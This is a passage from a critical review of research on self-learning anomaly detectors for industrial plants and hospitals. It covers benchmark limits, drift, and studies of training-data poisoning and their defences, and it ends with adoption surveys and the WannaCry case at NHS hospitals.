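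His false-positive rate has a similar limitation. The forecasting network produces about one score for every 20 from the other detectors, so at the same 0.1% rate it raises far fewer false alarms for staff, but it also has fewer chances to detect anything.

### How far Blakely's result reaches

The design cannot show that simulation causes the difference in detection, because the simulated chemical works and the real sodium loop are also different types of process. Blakely limited this problem by disturbing only temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities in both, but a simulated sodium loop or a real chemical works might have given different results.

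The test period also lies inside the training period, because each detector learned from the undisturbed record and then scored a disturbed copy of part of it. This design can test whether a disturbance looks different from normal operation, but not how well the detectors would work later, when the plant may have changed. Blakely did not measure how much the overlap helped or hurt each family of detectors. The detectors also do not update in use.

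The staged attacks were also a fairly undemanding test. No attacker adjusted an attack to stay below a detector's threshold. Blakely wrote the false values into the recordings afterwards, so the plant's controllers never responded to them, and he doesn't know whether that made detection easier or harder. In the sodium loop's record, 96.4% of the labelled segments are steady operation and none are start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects the neural detectors to overtake the classical ones in a plant that changes state often.

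The preprint has one author and has not yet passed peer review. He acknowledges that generative AI wrote and revised the analysis software and drafted text, under his review. Other groups should ideally repeat the work before anyone bases a purchasing decision on it.

The detectors ranked in a similar order on the two processes, which is more encouraging for people who have to choose from published tests. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, about 22% of the pairs of detectors changed places. The evidence is weak, because the correlation is statistically significant in some ways of pooling the results and not in others, and Blakely claims only a positive association. The order was more stable between the two processes than between two disturbances on the same process, so the choice of attacks in a test may affect which detector does best more than the choice of plant does.

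### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

Hartung and colleagues had already found a similar drop with ordinary faults. They tested 30 methods, 26 based on deep learning and four classical, on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The real data come from three scenarios at that plant: water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a mixture of ethers. The faults include clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator errors. Some occurred naturally, and the team induced others.

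The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real data. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three features of the real plant. Its sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulator's. Its faults develop gradually, whereas the simulator's begin as sudden steps and last for the rest of the run. Its controllers also counteract a fault as it develops, which masks its effect on the quantity that staff are watching. When a controller holds a temperature steady by opening a valve further, the change is still visible in the valve's position, so the researchers recommend that detectors monitor the controllers' commands as well as the readings.

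F1 fell partly because the simulator is too easy. Hartung and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an untrained network scored above 0.93 on it, and Kim and colleagues found something similar elsewhere. The real-plant scores are also less impressive than they look, because the test data contain many faults. An "always on" detector, which raises an alarm at every moment, has a detection rate of 100% and a precision equal to the share of faulty moments. The last column below gives such a detector's F1, calculated with the ordinary formula.

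| Scenario | Faulty share of test data | Average F1, 30 methods | Best F1 | F1 of an alarm that is always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Ethers | 36% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues use a version of F1 that measures how far the flagged intervals overlap with the true fault intervals. Even so, on two of the three scenarios the average method seems to do little or no better than an alarm that is always on. No control room would accept such an alarm, but F1 does not penalise it much when faults make up a quarter or more of the test.

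Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning consistently beats classical methods on real data, which seems to contradict Blakely. However, they compare the best of 26 deep methods with the best of four classical ones, and choose the best separately for each scenario. The winners average 0.624 over the three scenarios, while the best single deep method averages 0.590 and the best single classical method 0.562. The method that won on both water and butanol came 28th out of 30 on the ethers. When the supporting tables average results by family, classical methods rank fourth of six on F1 and first on the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds.

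Tuning may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Hartung and colleagues tried different settings for each method, within a 24-hour computing limit, and kept the best. Blakely gave every detector a single configuration for both processes, which probably put neural networks at a disadvantage because they usually have more settings to get wrong. That protocol may also be closer to practice at a small utility with no staff to tune a network.

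Better data are becoming available. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published records from real chemical processes, including one running at the chemical company BASF. They argue that simulated data are generally not an adequate substitute. BASF withholds some details of its process, so outsiders can test a detector on the records but can't always work out why it failed.

### Attacks on testbeds

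SWaT and WADI are testbeds for water treatment and water distribution, and HAI is an industrial testbed that combines real hardware with simulation. Their operators built them for research and deliberately attacked them, which makes them more realistic than a simulator but less realistic than a working utility. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined the outputs of five published detectors on all three testbeds, without point adjustment.

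Their most useful result for an operator is that a threshold set on training data can produce far more false alarms than planned. They scored each detector's prediction errors by how far they departed from its errors on normal training data, and set the threshold so that 1% of the training moments would exceed it. On the later SWaT test data, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal moments. With a decision every 30 seconds, staff who had planned for 29 false alarms a day would get about 2,300. The fifth detector, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from its normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

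Three of the four failing detectors still had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.85, because attacked moments tended to score higher than normal ones even though nearly all scores were above the threshold. Reporting only AUC would have hidden their failure. The detectors ranked differently again on WADI, where AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 and GeCo, the best of the five on SWaT, reached only 0.68. Shi and colleagues don't claim to know what physical change caused the shift in SWaT's normal data.

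Blakely set his thresholds on data that the detectors had already seen, which guaranteed the 0.1% false-positive rate. An operator has to set the threshold before the data arrive, and most of the detectors tested on SWaT failed at that step.

Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, built an automated attacker that searches for new ways to disrupt a process, and a detector that learns in rounds from the cases it got wrong. They tested both on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks. Counted by whole attacks, the finished detector caught 89 of 103 on the simulator and 38 of 44 on the arm, 86% in each case. With only 44 attacks on the arm, the 95% confidence interval for the arm's detection rate runs from about 73% to 94%.

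That 86% cannot be compared with the figures in Blakely's table, because Hu and colleagues counted attacks while he counted moments, and the attacks were of a different kind. On the simulator, Hu and colleagues judged an attack by whether it broke an operating limit, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa, at which the plant shuts itself down. The attacks in Blakely's second tier stay inside the permitted range. Hu and colleagues' detector also differs from the self-learning products described earlier because it learns from examples of attacks. A hospital has few such examples and would be very unlikely to run an automated attacker on its wards to collect more.

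### Commercial products and hospital networks

The detectors discussed so far are all research algorithms. A commercial product adds signatures, rules, alarm grouping and a screen that staff have to interpret, and any of these can make it perform better or worse than its algorithm alone. The four products that McCarthy and colleagues installed in NIST's laboratory were closer to what an operator buys, but they ran one at a time and used different kinds of data, so the exercise is a poor basis for ranking them. Staging an anomaly in a laboratory can show that a product recognises that anomaly, but not how many false alarms it will raise at a substation during a storm, because the laboratory doesn't reproduce those conditions.

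None of the experiments above used hospital traffic. The hospital system most like those tested is probably the ventilation or heating plant, where physical readings hold steady for long periods. Results from a sodium loop are much weaker evidence about infusion pumps and patient monitors, whose normal traffic changes whenever staff move a device to another bed.

A benchmark on medical-device traffic can overstate a detector's precision, even if the devices are real, because attacks usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of traffic on a ward. If a detector flags 95% of attacked moments and 1% of normal ones, 98% of its alarms are correct in a test set where 30% of the moments are attacks. With one hour of attack a year, as in the previous section's table, about 1% of its alarms are correct.

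The false-positive rate is the more transferable of the two figures, provided that the normal traffic was realistic. Traffic from ten devices on a laboratory bench doesn't show what happens when staff lend a device to another ward or a cleaner unplugs it. A recording from a working hospital would include such events, but a week-long recording may contain no software updates or new equipment. Researchers also can't safely attack a pump that is treating someone, so they have to attack a spare device or add malicious messages to a recording afterwards, as Blakely did. With the second method, the device never reacts to the attack.

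### What carries over to a particular site

A detector's failures in a test are more likely to carry over to other plants than its successes. Blakely's change-point detector missed a constant offset because of the way it calculates its score, so it will miss one in a hospital boiler room too. Nothing guaranteed that his classical detectors' perfect scores would carry over, and the one for flow oscillation fell to almost zero on the second process. An operator can therefore use a published test to rule out a detector or to choose two with different blind spots, but the test's ranking of detectors is a weaker guide.

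The detector's threshold has to be set, and its false-positive rate measured, at the site itself. The false-positive rate is easy to measure because the detector makes thousands of decisions every normal day. The detection rate is harder, since each data point requires a staged attack and people to run it safely. If a utility stages 20 attacks and the detector catches all of them, the true miss rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

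## Experiments with changing and tampered data

A false-positive rate measured at a site applies only while the site stays the same. Researchers test how a detector's performance changes over time by running it on later recordings from the same equipment. They also corrupt the data it learns from to test how easily an intruder could mislead it. Much of this work uses SWaT, the water-treatment testbed described in the previous section. These experiments are closer to self-learning defence than ordinary detection tests are, but their detectors learn only once or in separate rounds, not after every reading.

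### One detector, three years of recordings

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, built a detector that treats SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators as points in a network. Its attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each device when predicting another's readings, and its anomaly score is the average prediction error. They trained it on normal operation from 2015 and ran it on recordings from 2017 and 2019. The model did not keep learning after training, so this part of the work shows how drift affects a fixed detector.

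They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which derives it from recent normal scores to control the false-alarm rate. For example, an operator might set aside 999 normal scores and use the highest as the threshold. If the next normal score behaves like those 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm. This reasoning applies to any detector, however its scores are distributed.

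Koistinen and colleagues applied the method to upward jumps in the anomaly score, not to the score itself:

cₜ = max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a decision every ten seconds, that is about one false alarm every three hours.

On the 2015 data, this threshold caught 20 of 41 attacks at the intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 caught only 15, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. However, the conformal version had an F1 of 0.03, against 0.77 for the other. A jump usually occurs at only one or two moments of an attack, so the detector flags very few of the attacked moments even when it catches the attack. The count of 20 is slightly overstated, because it includes an alarm that sounded 15 seconds before the attack's recorded start. The detector also pointed to an affected component in only 15 of the 20 cases.

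The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration scores and later normal scores would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. Drift breaks this assumption. When a sensor ages or staff replace a pump, later normal scores tend to be higher than the calibration scores, so the chance of a false alarm rises above 1 in 1,000. Even without drift, the assumption holds only approximately, because readings taken ten seconds apart resemble each other.

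This failure is also a useful warning, because the operator knows in advance how often normal scores should cross the threshold. A sustained rise above that rate suggests that the baseline is out of date. On the 2017 data the false-positive rate rose about tenfold, to roughly 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors caused most of them, especially a water-quality analyser called AIT201. Koistinen and colleagues did not investigate what had happened to it. They could count every alarm as false because the 2017 recording contains no attacks, but on a live network an intruder could cause the same rise.

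### What recalibration recovered

The experiments tested two remedies. Recalibration keeps the old model but sets a new threshold using its scores on newer normal data. Retraining builds a new model from newer data.

| Model trained on | Threshold set on | Tested on | False-positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | 0.1% | 20 of 41 |
| 2015 | 2015 | 2017 | about 1% | no attacks in the data |
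| 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | back to target | detection ability lost |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | on target | detection poor |

Both remedies controlled the false alarms, but neither detected the attacks well enough to be useful. An operator who monitored only the number of alarms would have concluded that the detector was working again.

Koistinen and colleagues explain this with two kinds of drift. In covariate drift, the readings change but the relations between them do not, as when a sensor slowly loses accuracy, and a new threshold can correct for it. In concept drift, the relations themselves change, for example because engineers reconfigure the plant, and the model needs retraining. They take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence of concept drift. But retraining should have fixed concept drift, and the model trained on 2017 data also did badly. The testbed may have changed again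 before 2019, or the 2019 attacks may have been harder to detect. The 2019 recordings last about eight hours in total and contain 11 attacks, which is too little data to tell. At a rate of 0.1%, eight hours should produce only about three false alarms, so even the finding that the rate stayed on target is based on very few events.

A version of the detector that used network traffic and message contents did no better. After recalibration or retraining, it kept to the target false-alarm rate but found only two of six attacks, compared with about half in 2015.

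Conformal thresholds also need a lot of stable data. The calibration set was a tenth of about a week's recording, or 5,000 to 6,000 scores, so only five or six scores lay above the 0.1% threshold. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that one false alarm every six months can be too many in industry. With one score every ten seconds, that is a rate of about one in a million, and calibrating for it would take at least a million normal scores. Collecting a million would take 116 days of operation without intruders or drift, which few hospitals could provide.

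### A detector that retrains itself

*Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to drift automatically. The system forecasts each record from earlier ones and calculates the probability that the actual record is anomalous. It then compares the share of anomalous records in the latest window with the share in the previous window. If the share rises far enough, the system declares drift, collects new records and retrains the forecasting model on them.

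They compared it with their own earlier method, which forecasts in the same way but does not adapt. Adaptation raised the AUC from 82.2% to 89.7% on KDDCup99, from 79.3% to 80.7% on a second dataset and from 80.3% to 83.1% on a third. KDDCup99, where the gain was largest, is a benchmark from 1999 with attacks inserted by hand.

The test resembles live use in that the system learned from the first 10% of each recording and then received the remaining 90% in order. Otherwise the resemblance is weak. The second set, IoTID20, comes from virtual machines that imitate household and industrial devices, and the researchers cut it down to 6,253 records. The third comes from industrial components arranged to mimic a working installation. No staff responded to the alarms, and nothing depended on the outcome. The researchers measured AUC and processing speed but not the false-positive rate at a chosen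 threshold, so a buyer can't work out how many alarms the system would raise in a day.

The retraining rule is a greater concern. Koistinen and colleagues treat a rise in alarms as a reason to check the detector, but here it starts retraining automatically. A long attack that produces many anomalous records could also trigger retraining. The published algorithm adds incoming records to the retraining set without first removing the anomalous ones, so the system could learn to treat an intrusion as normal. The tuning procedure can also favour settings that miss attacks, because it searches for the lowest overall anomaly rate and missed attacks lower that rate.

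### Gradual poisoning, from networks to water tanks

Researchers have studied deliberate tampering for much longer. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested it on a detector for large computer networks. The detector applied principal component analysis (PCA), one of the classical methods in Blakely's tests, to the traffic on different links. An attacker who added moderate amounts of misleading traffic while the detector was learning could make a later attack much more likely to pass unnoticed. A companion paper from the same year, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that an attacker who spreads the poisoning over a longer period needs less extra traffic. As a defence, the group built a version of PCA on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme data points. Poisoning considerably distorted the ordinary detector but had little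 effect on the robust version.

Industrial experiments came a decade later and had mixed results. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) presented neural detectors that keep retraining as fairly robust to gradual poisoning. Later that year, they and a colleague reported much more successful attacks. The two papers suggest that a detector's resistance to one way of generating poisoned data is weak evidence that it will resist another, which fits Kloft and Laskov's argument that experiments cannot establish a security guarantee.

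The later study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), considers an attacker who controls one sensor at a water plant. The attacker wants to report a false water level so that the controller overfills or drains a tank. A freshly trained detector would flag the false readings, so the attacker first corrupts its training data. The detector is an autoencoder that is retrained periodically, using only data that has not triggered an alarm, so the poisoned readings must stay below the alarm threshold. They must also leave the detector able to recognise normal operation, since a burst of false alarms would expose the attacker.

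The researchers tried seven SWaT attacks against detectors that examined readings in sequences of four different lengths, giving 28 combinations. One poisoning method succeeded in 25 of them and another in 20. Learning only from data that raised no alarm was not enough to protect the detector because, as with the moving average, a slow enough shift never triggers the alarm.

These results assume a very capable attacker who knows the model's internal settings and when it will retrain. The attacks also ran on recorded data rather than a live plant that could react. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as there was in the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues regard this as some natural protection, because a long campaign gives staff more time to notice, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo the attacker's progress.

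In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, an extended version of the work, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical process whose controllers respond to the false readings. They point out that this response can make the tampering easier to detect and the eventual attack less effective. Recorded data can't respond this way, so experiments on recordings probably make poisoning look easier than it would be on equipment under active control. This protection would not help much with a hospital's login records, because no controller keeps them steady.

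### When attacks are already in the training data

Bad data can reach a detector without anyone planning to poison it. Staff may export a year of plant records without noticing that an intruder was active in March, or mark the wrong hours as an attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, August 2026) examined this problem using 11 detectors on SWaT. The researchers added attack data to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of it. In some runs they chose the attack data at random, and in others they chose the moments most similar to average normal operation. In a third kind of run, they added random noise to some of the normal records.

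Each detector trained once and then stopped learning, so the study gives direct evidence about a first baseline and periodic retraining from an archive, but not about a product that updates continuously. The table gives F1 without point adjustment. Each detector's worst result is the worst across all 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it compares new data with | F1, clean training | F1, worst case | Attacks missed, clean training |
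|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | its own reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | how crowded the nearby training points are | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Angle-based detector | angles to nearby training points | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Autoencoder | its own reconstruction of one moment | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | the fifth-closest training point | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
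| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| PCA | how readings usually move together | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Histogram detector | the usual range of each reading | 0.77 | 0.76 | 34% |
| Cluster-based detector | eight clusters of training data | 0.75 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | how easily random splits separate a point | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |
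| Minimum covariance determinant | a centre calculated without outlying points | 0.73 | 0.60 | 32% |

The last column counts attacked moments, except for the LSTM autoencoder, where it counts 30-step sequences that include an attack.

Contamination reversed much of the detector ranking. Three of the five best detectors on clean data fell to an F1 of about 0.2, no better than an alarm that is always on, which would score 0.22 because attacks make up 12% of the data. Each of the three missed more than 70% of attacked moments in at least one condition. Even a small amount of contamination did serious damage. With randomly chosen attack data equal to 1% of the training set, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.85 to about 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44.

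PCA, the SVM, the histogram detector and the isolation forest never lost more than 0.07, probably because they summarise the whole training set, so a few bad records have little influence. A nearest-neighbour detector checks only whether similar data exist anywhere in the training set, so a handful of attack records can make a repeat of that attack look familiar.

The test may exaggerate this effect. For all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random by individual time point, so the contaminated training set and the test set could contain readings from the same attack a few seconds apart. This is a fair model of an intruder who returns and repeats the same attack, but a poor model of a new attack, which might look nothing like the contaminating records. However, the test was lenient in how it set thresholds. The researchers set every threshold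 on clean data with correctly labelled attacks, and an operator whose archive is contaminated would probably have neither.

Random noise in the normal records did little harm at the one strength tested. This result does not cover a sensor that consistently reads too high.

PCA's good result seems to contradict Rubinstein and colleagues' finding that poisoning distorted it badly. The results probably differ because Rubinstein and colleagues designed their misleading traffic to distort PCA, whereas Ozbek and colleagues used attack records that were not tailored to any detector. PCA may therefore tolerate a carelessly compiled archive and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows that the operator uses PCA.

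### Defences and what they cost

Kravchik and colleagues also tested some defences on their industrial detector. Halving the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made the attacker use more poisoned data and caused many attempts to fail. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms, but a site with noisier data or more drift would have less room to lower it. Judging longer sequences of readings also helped. In one of the tank attacks, the attacker needed one poisoned sample against the shortest sequences and 32 against the longest.

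Another option was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either one did. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 62 samples to hide the larger of two attacks from both detectors, compared with eight and five when each ran alone, but the attack still succeeded. Limiting the autoencoder's output prevented the model from learning to reproduce values beyond a fixed range, however long the attacker continued, but it would also prevent the model from learning a legitimate change beyond that range.

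| Defence | What the experiments found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: learn only from data that raised no alarm | Kravchik and colleagues still poisoned 25 of 28 combinations | a sudden legitimate change stays out of the baseline until a person accepts it |
| Robust estimators | poisoning had little effect on the robust PCA of Rubinstein and colleagues | possibly weaker detection on clean data |
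| Lower alarm threshold | many poisoning attempts failed | more false alarms where normal data are noisy |
| Longer sequences | poisoning usually took longer | F1 on SWaT fell from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83 |
| Two detectors | poisoning took much longer on an artificial signal | more computing, and false alarms from both |
| Delayed learning | not measured in these studies | alarms last longer after a legitimate change |
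| Frozen reference | no direct test against poisoning in these studies | the saved copy goes out of date |

Robust methods have the best evidence, but methods called "robust" do not always withstand contaminated data. The minimum covariance determinant, a standard robust estimator designed to ignore outlying points, lost 0.13 in the contamination study, more than ordinary PCA. The four detectors that lost least to contamination missed 29% to 42% of attacked moments after clean training, while the five with the highest F1 missed 14% to 23%. An operator confident that its records are clean would therefore miss more attacked moments by choosing one of those four. Few operators can be that confident, however, and some of the other detectors lost much more when the archive was contaminated.

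Delayed learning, such as the 24-hour hold that Kloft and Laskov suggested, also gives staff time to discover an intrusion and discard the affected records. The delay needed depends on how long intruders usually stay hidden at the site, and a day would do little against one who stays hidden for months. Each extra day of delay means another day of false alarms after a ward opens or a utility connects new equipment.

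A frozen reference copy of the detector should work well against gradual poisoning. In Kravchik and colleagues' experiments, the detector would have caught each attack before the poisoning began, so a copy saved then should still have caught it afterwards. But Koistinen and colleagues' 2015 model was effectively a frozen reference by 2017, when it raised three or four false alarms an hour. An operator would have to renew the copy before it raised that many, and each time could save a poisoned version.

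### No long record from a live site

None of these studies used a commercial product or data from a hospital ward, and none followed a continuously updating product at a working hospital or utility for months. The SWaT recordings span four years but cover only 11 days in 2015, six in 2017 and two half-days in 2019, so they cannot show whether the baseline went out of date gradually or suddenly when someone replaced an instrument. An operator would need to know this to decide how often to recalibrate.

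The experiments also test drift and tampering separately. Koistinen and colleagues studied drift without any tampering with the training data, while the poisoning and contamination studies on SWaT used data from a single period. A self-learning defence has to deal with both at once. Ordinary changes in the plant may undo the effects of an attacker's tampering, as Kravchik and colleagues expect, or they may help hide it, because staff who are used to seeing the baseline move have less reason to question another small shift.

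## Adoption surveys and case reports from hospitals and energy operators

Hospitals and energy companies run commercial self-learning defence products, so some evidence from live sites exists, although nobody collected it as an experiment. It comes from surveys, in which organisations say what they use, and from case reports, in which a supplier or customer describes an attack. The surveys show that AI is fairly common in security work, but none of their figures isolates self-learning defence. The case reports name hospitals that bought it, but most of their claims about results come from the company that sold it.

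### What the surveys count

An organisation can report that it "uses AI in security" when its only AI is an e-mail filter that the supplier trained elsewhere. Another may have software that learns a baseline on its own network but still require a person to approve every block. A survey can therefore show how many hospitals let a self-learning system act alone only if it has separate questions about whether the software learns on the hospital's network and whether it can act without approval.

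The best-known healthcare survey comes from HIMSS, a membership body for people who work in health technology. Its 2024 round received answers from 273 security professionals (HIMSS, 2025). According to HealthExec's *HIMSS survey report*, only half of them worked for hospitals and other care providers, and the rest worked for vendors, consultancies, government bodies and other organisations.

The longest survey series for industry, including energy, comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 professionals, of whom 20% (about 66) worked in energy. SANS asked, "Are you using ICS/OT-specific detection capabilities?", where ICS means industrial control systems, a part of OT. Respondents who were using them could choose from a list of types that included signature detection, "protocol-aware anomaly detection"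 and detection logic the organisation had written itself, for example from internal baselines. The options do not distinguish fixed baselines from those that update continuously.

Respondents to the same survey also reported what they had newly deployed or significantly expanded in the previous 12 months. One option was "AI/ML-driven anomaly detection or predictive maintenance technologies". Predictive maintenance estimates when a machine will wear out, so a plant that forecasts bearing failures would choose the same option as one that looks for intruders.

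The 2026 round was larger, with 696 practitioners, as Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports. Security vendors have also paid for surveys. Takepoint Research ran one for the OT security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave and a trade outlet. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents the findings but gives no sample size. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators, and Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) summarises the results.

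| Survey | Figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HIMSS, 2024 | 34% use AI for cybersecurity | what the AI does and where it learned |
| SANS, 2025 | 49% use detection made for industrial systems | whether it relies on signatures, a fixed baseline or continued learning |
| SANS, 2025 | 12% added or expanded automated-response tools within a year | how many already had them, and whether they follow fixed rules |
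| SANS, 2026 | 33% are deploying AI or automation to cover staff shortages | how many use AI at all |
| Takepoint, 2026 | 31.5% use AI for network monitoring and anomaly detection | whether the baseline keeps learning |
| Takepoint, 2026 | 5.0% have agentic AI (AI that plans and carries out its own steps) in production for OT security | what it may do without approval |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 15% contain incidents in minutes through automation | whether any learning is involved |

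About a third of respondents in both the HIMSS and Takepoint surveys reported some use of AI in security. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the HIMSS figure represents about 93 people, and only about 46 of them worked for care providers if those respondents answered like the rest. The figures closest to autonomous response range from 5% to 15%, but they measure different things, and the 15% would include fixed rules such as "disconnect any computer that contacts this address". Multiplying a third by 15% would not give the share of operators with a self-learning system that acts alone, because the two groups may overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

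Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* also reports from the 2026 SANS survey that real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common AI or automation investment, at 42%. The article doesn't make clear whether this means 42% of all respondents or 42% of the organisations deploying AI or automation, which would be about 14% of all respondents, so neither reading is safe to quote.

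Industrial monitoring in general has spread since 2019. SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* reports that 33% of respondents had OT-specific monitoring in 2019 and 52% had it in 2024. The 2025 figure of 49% is not evidence of a decline, because the question was slightly different and even a random sample of 330 would have a margin of error of about five points.

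Operators that have detection often don't extend it to the machinery. Christopher reports that only 20% of respondents had full visibility of the plant's operations systems, and only 10% had full visibility of the supervisory systems below them, where staff monitor and control the process. Only 18% described coverage of field and remote sites, such as substations and wind farms, as full or nearly full. A utility that reports using anomaly detection may therefore have none at most of its substations.

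### Figures that are easy to misread

SANS ran a separate survey on AI threats in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. None of these is a security use, so the figure shouldn't count towards an estimate of how many operators defend themselves with AI.

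The same survey gives a reason to doubt what respondents say about how much authority their AI has. Among the organisations with operational AI, 26% said that it could write data or commands back to the control systems, and another 26% did not know whether it could. Some respondents may likewise not know whether their security software can block traffic without human approval. To get a reliable answer, a survey would have to ask them to check the setting.

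SANS found that dedicated industrial detection platforms caught 38% of the 2026 incidents, more than any other method. This is good evidence that such platforms find real intrusions. The 38% is not a detection rate, because the total excludes undiscovered incidents and many respondents may have had no such platform. It also doesn't measure the contribution of learning separately, since these platforms usually combine baselines with signatures and rules.

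Darktrace sells a product that addresses the problem its annual survey covers. For *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the company surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals, 46% of whom felt inadequately prepared for AI-driven threats, compared with 45% a year earlier and 60% in 2024. The share was 77% in Japan and 21% in Brazil, a gap that Darktrace links to cultural differences, so the answers measure confidence at least as much as defences. Darktrace goes on to recommend its own self-learning product, but these figures do not show how many organisations use such a product or let it act alone.

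The vendors' surveys also differ on what holds buyers back. Darktrace places lack of money near the bottom of the list of obstacles. Armis, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 1,900 IT decision-makers in several industries. TechTarget's *Geopolitical tensions, AI cyberthreats challenge healthcare resilience* reports that 58% of the healthcare respondents lacked the budget and resources for AI-powered security, up from 50% a year earlier. In the 2026 SANS survey, 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding industrial detection. Hospitals and plants may have less money than Darktrace's typical respondent. Respondents to the AI-threat survey most often blamed a shortage of AI skills and doubts about whether they could trust the technology. Better evidence could reduce those doubts.

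Sponsorship doesn't make a survey wrong, and SANS surveys have sponsors too. Acronis, a backup and security company, sponsored the 2025 report, and Claroty says in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* that it is "proud to sponsor" the next one. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) lists a marketing director from the vendor OPSWAT as co-presenter of the AI-threat results. The difference is that Christopher prints the questions and answer options, so readers can see what a percentage means.

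### WannaCry and the NHS

The first prominent hospital case began on 12 May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread to computers worldwide, encrypting files and demanding payment, and disrupted many hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Four days later, Information Age's *NHS Trust successfully fought back WannaCry ransomware with AI* (2017) reported Darktrace's claim that several customers, including one NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), had detected the attack within minutes and contained it before it did any damage.

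Darktrace did not name the trust. It had sold its customers the Enterprise Immune System, which learns a "pattern of life" for each user and device, and offered an add-on called Antigena, which could slow or stop a suspicious connection. The article describes what Antigena can do in general but not how it was set up at this trust. It also states that the software alerted customers. Antigena may have cut the connections by itself, or staff may have read an alert and unplugged some computers. Either would be a success, but only the first would be evidence for autonomous response.

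Other things could also have limited the damage. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch that blocked WannaCry's main method of spreading. The ransomware also tried to contact a particular web address before encrypting anything, and stopped if it got an answer. A British researcher registered that address on the afternoon of the outbreak, after which copies that could reach it did no harm. A trust with mostly patched computers, or one that the malware reached late in the day, could have had a small outbreak without any detection software.

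Around two thirds of trusts in England also escaped known disruption from WannaCry. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK, later found that the attack had affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. Few of the others can have had Darktrace, since its technology was in only nine NHS organisations a year later. This doesn't disprove the claim, because Darktrace says that the malware did get into its customer's network. Nobody has published the fair comparison, which would be with other trusts where WannaCry infected at least one computer and then stopped.

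In August 2018, Digital Health's *NHS trusts sign up to Darktrace threat-hunting software* repeated the claim without its source, reporting only that Antigena "was credited" with helping to interrupt WannaCry in the NHS. A reader could easily mistake a supplier's statement for the finding of an official review. The article's main news was that four trusts had signed contracts: Milton Keynes University Hospital, Royal Free London, Luton and Dunstable, and West Suffolk.

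### Milton Keynes University Hospital

Of the NHS purchases, Milton Keynes's is the best documented. *Making Strides in Cybersecurity* (Allocato and Knudsen, 2018), a case study for the market research company IDC, describes a hospital with about 548 beds and more than 4,000 staff. WannaCry prompted the hospital to look for better protection, and it followed the example of West Suffolk, its partner in an NHS technology programme.

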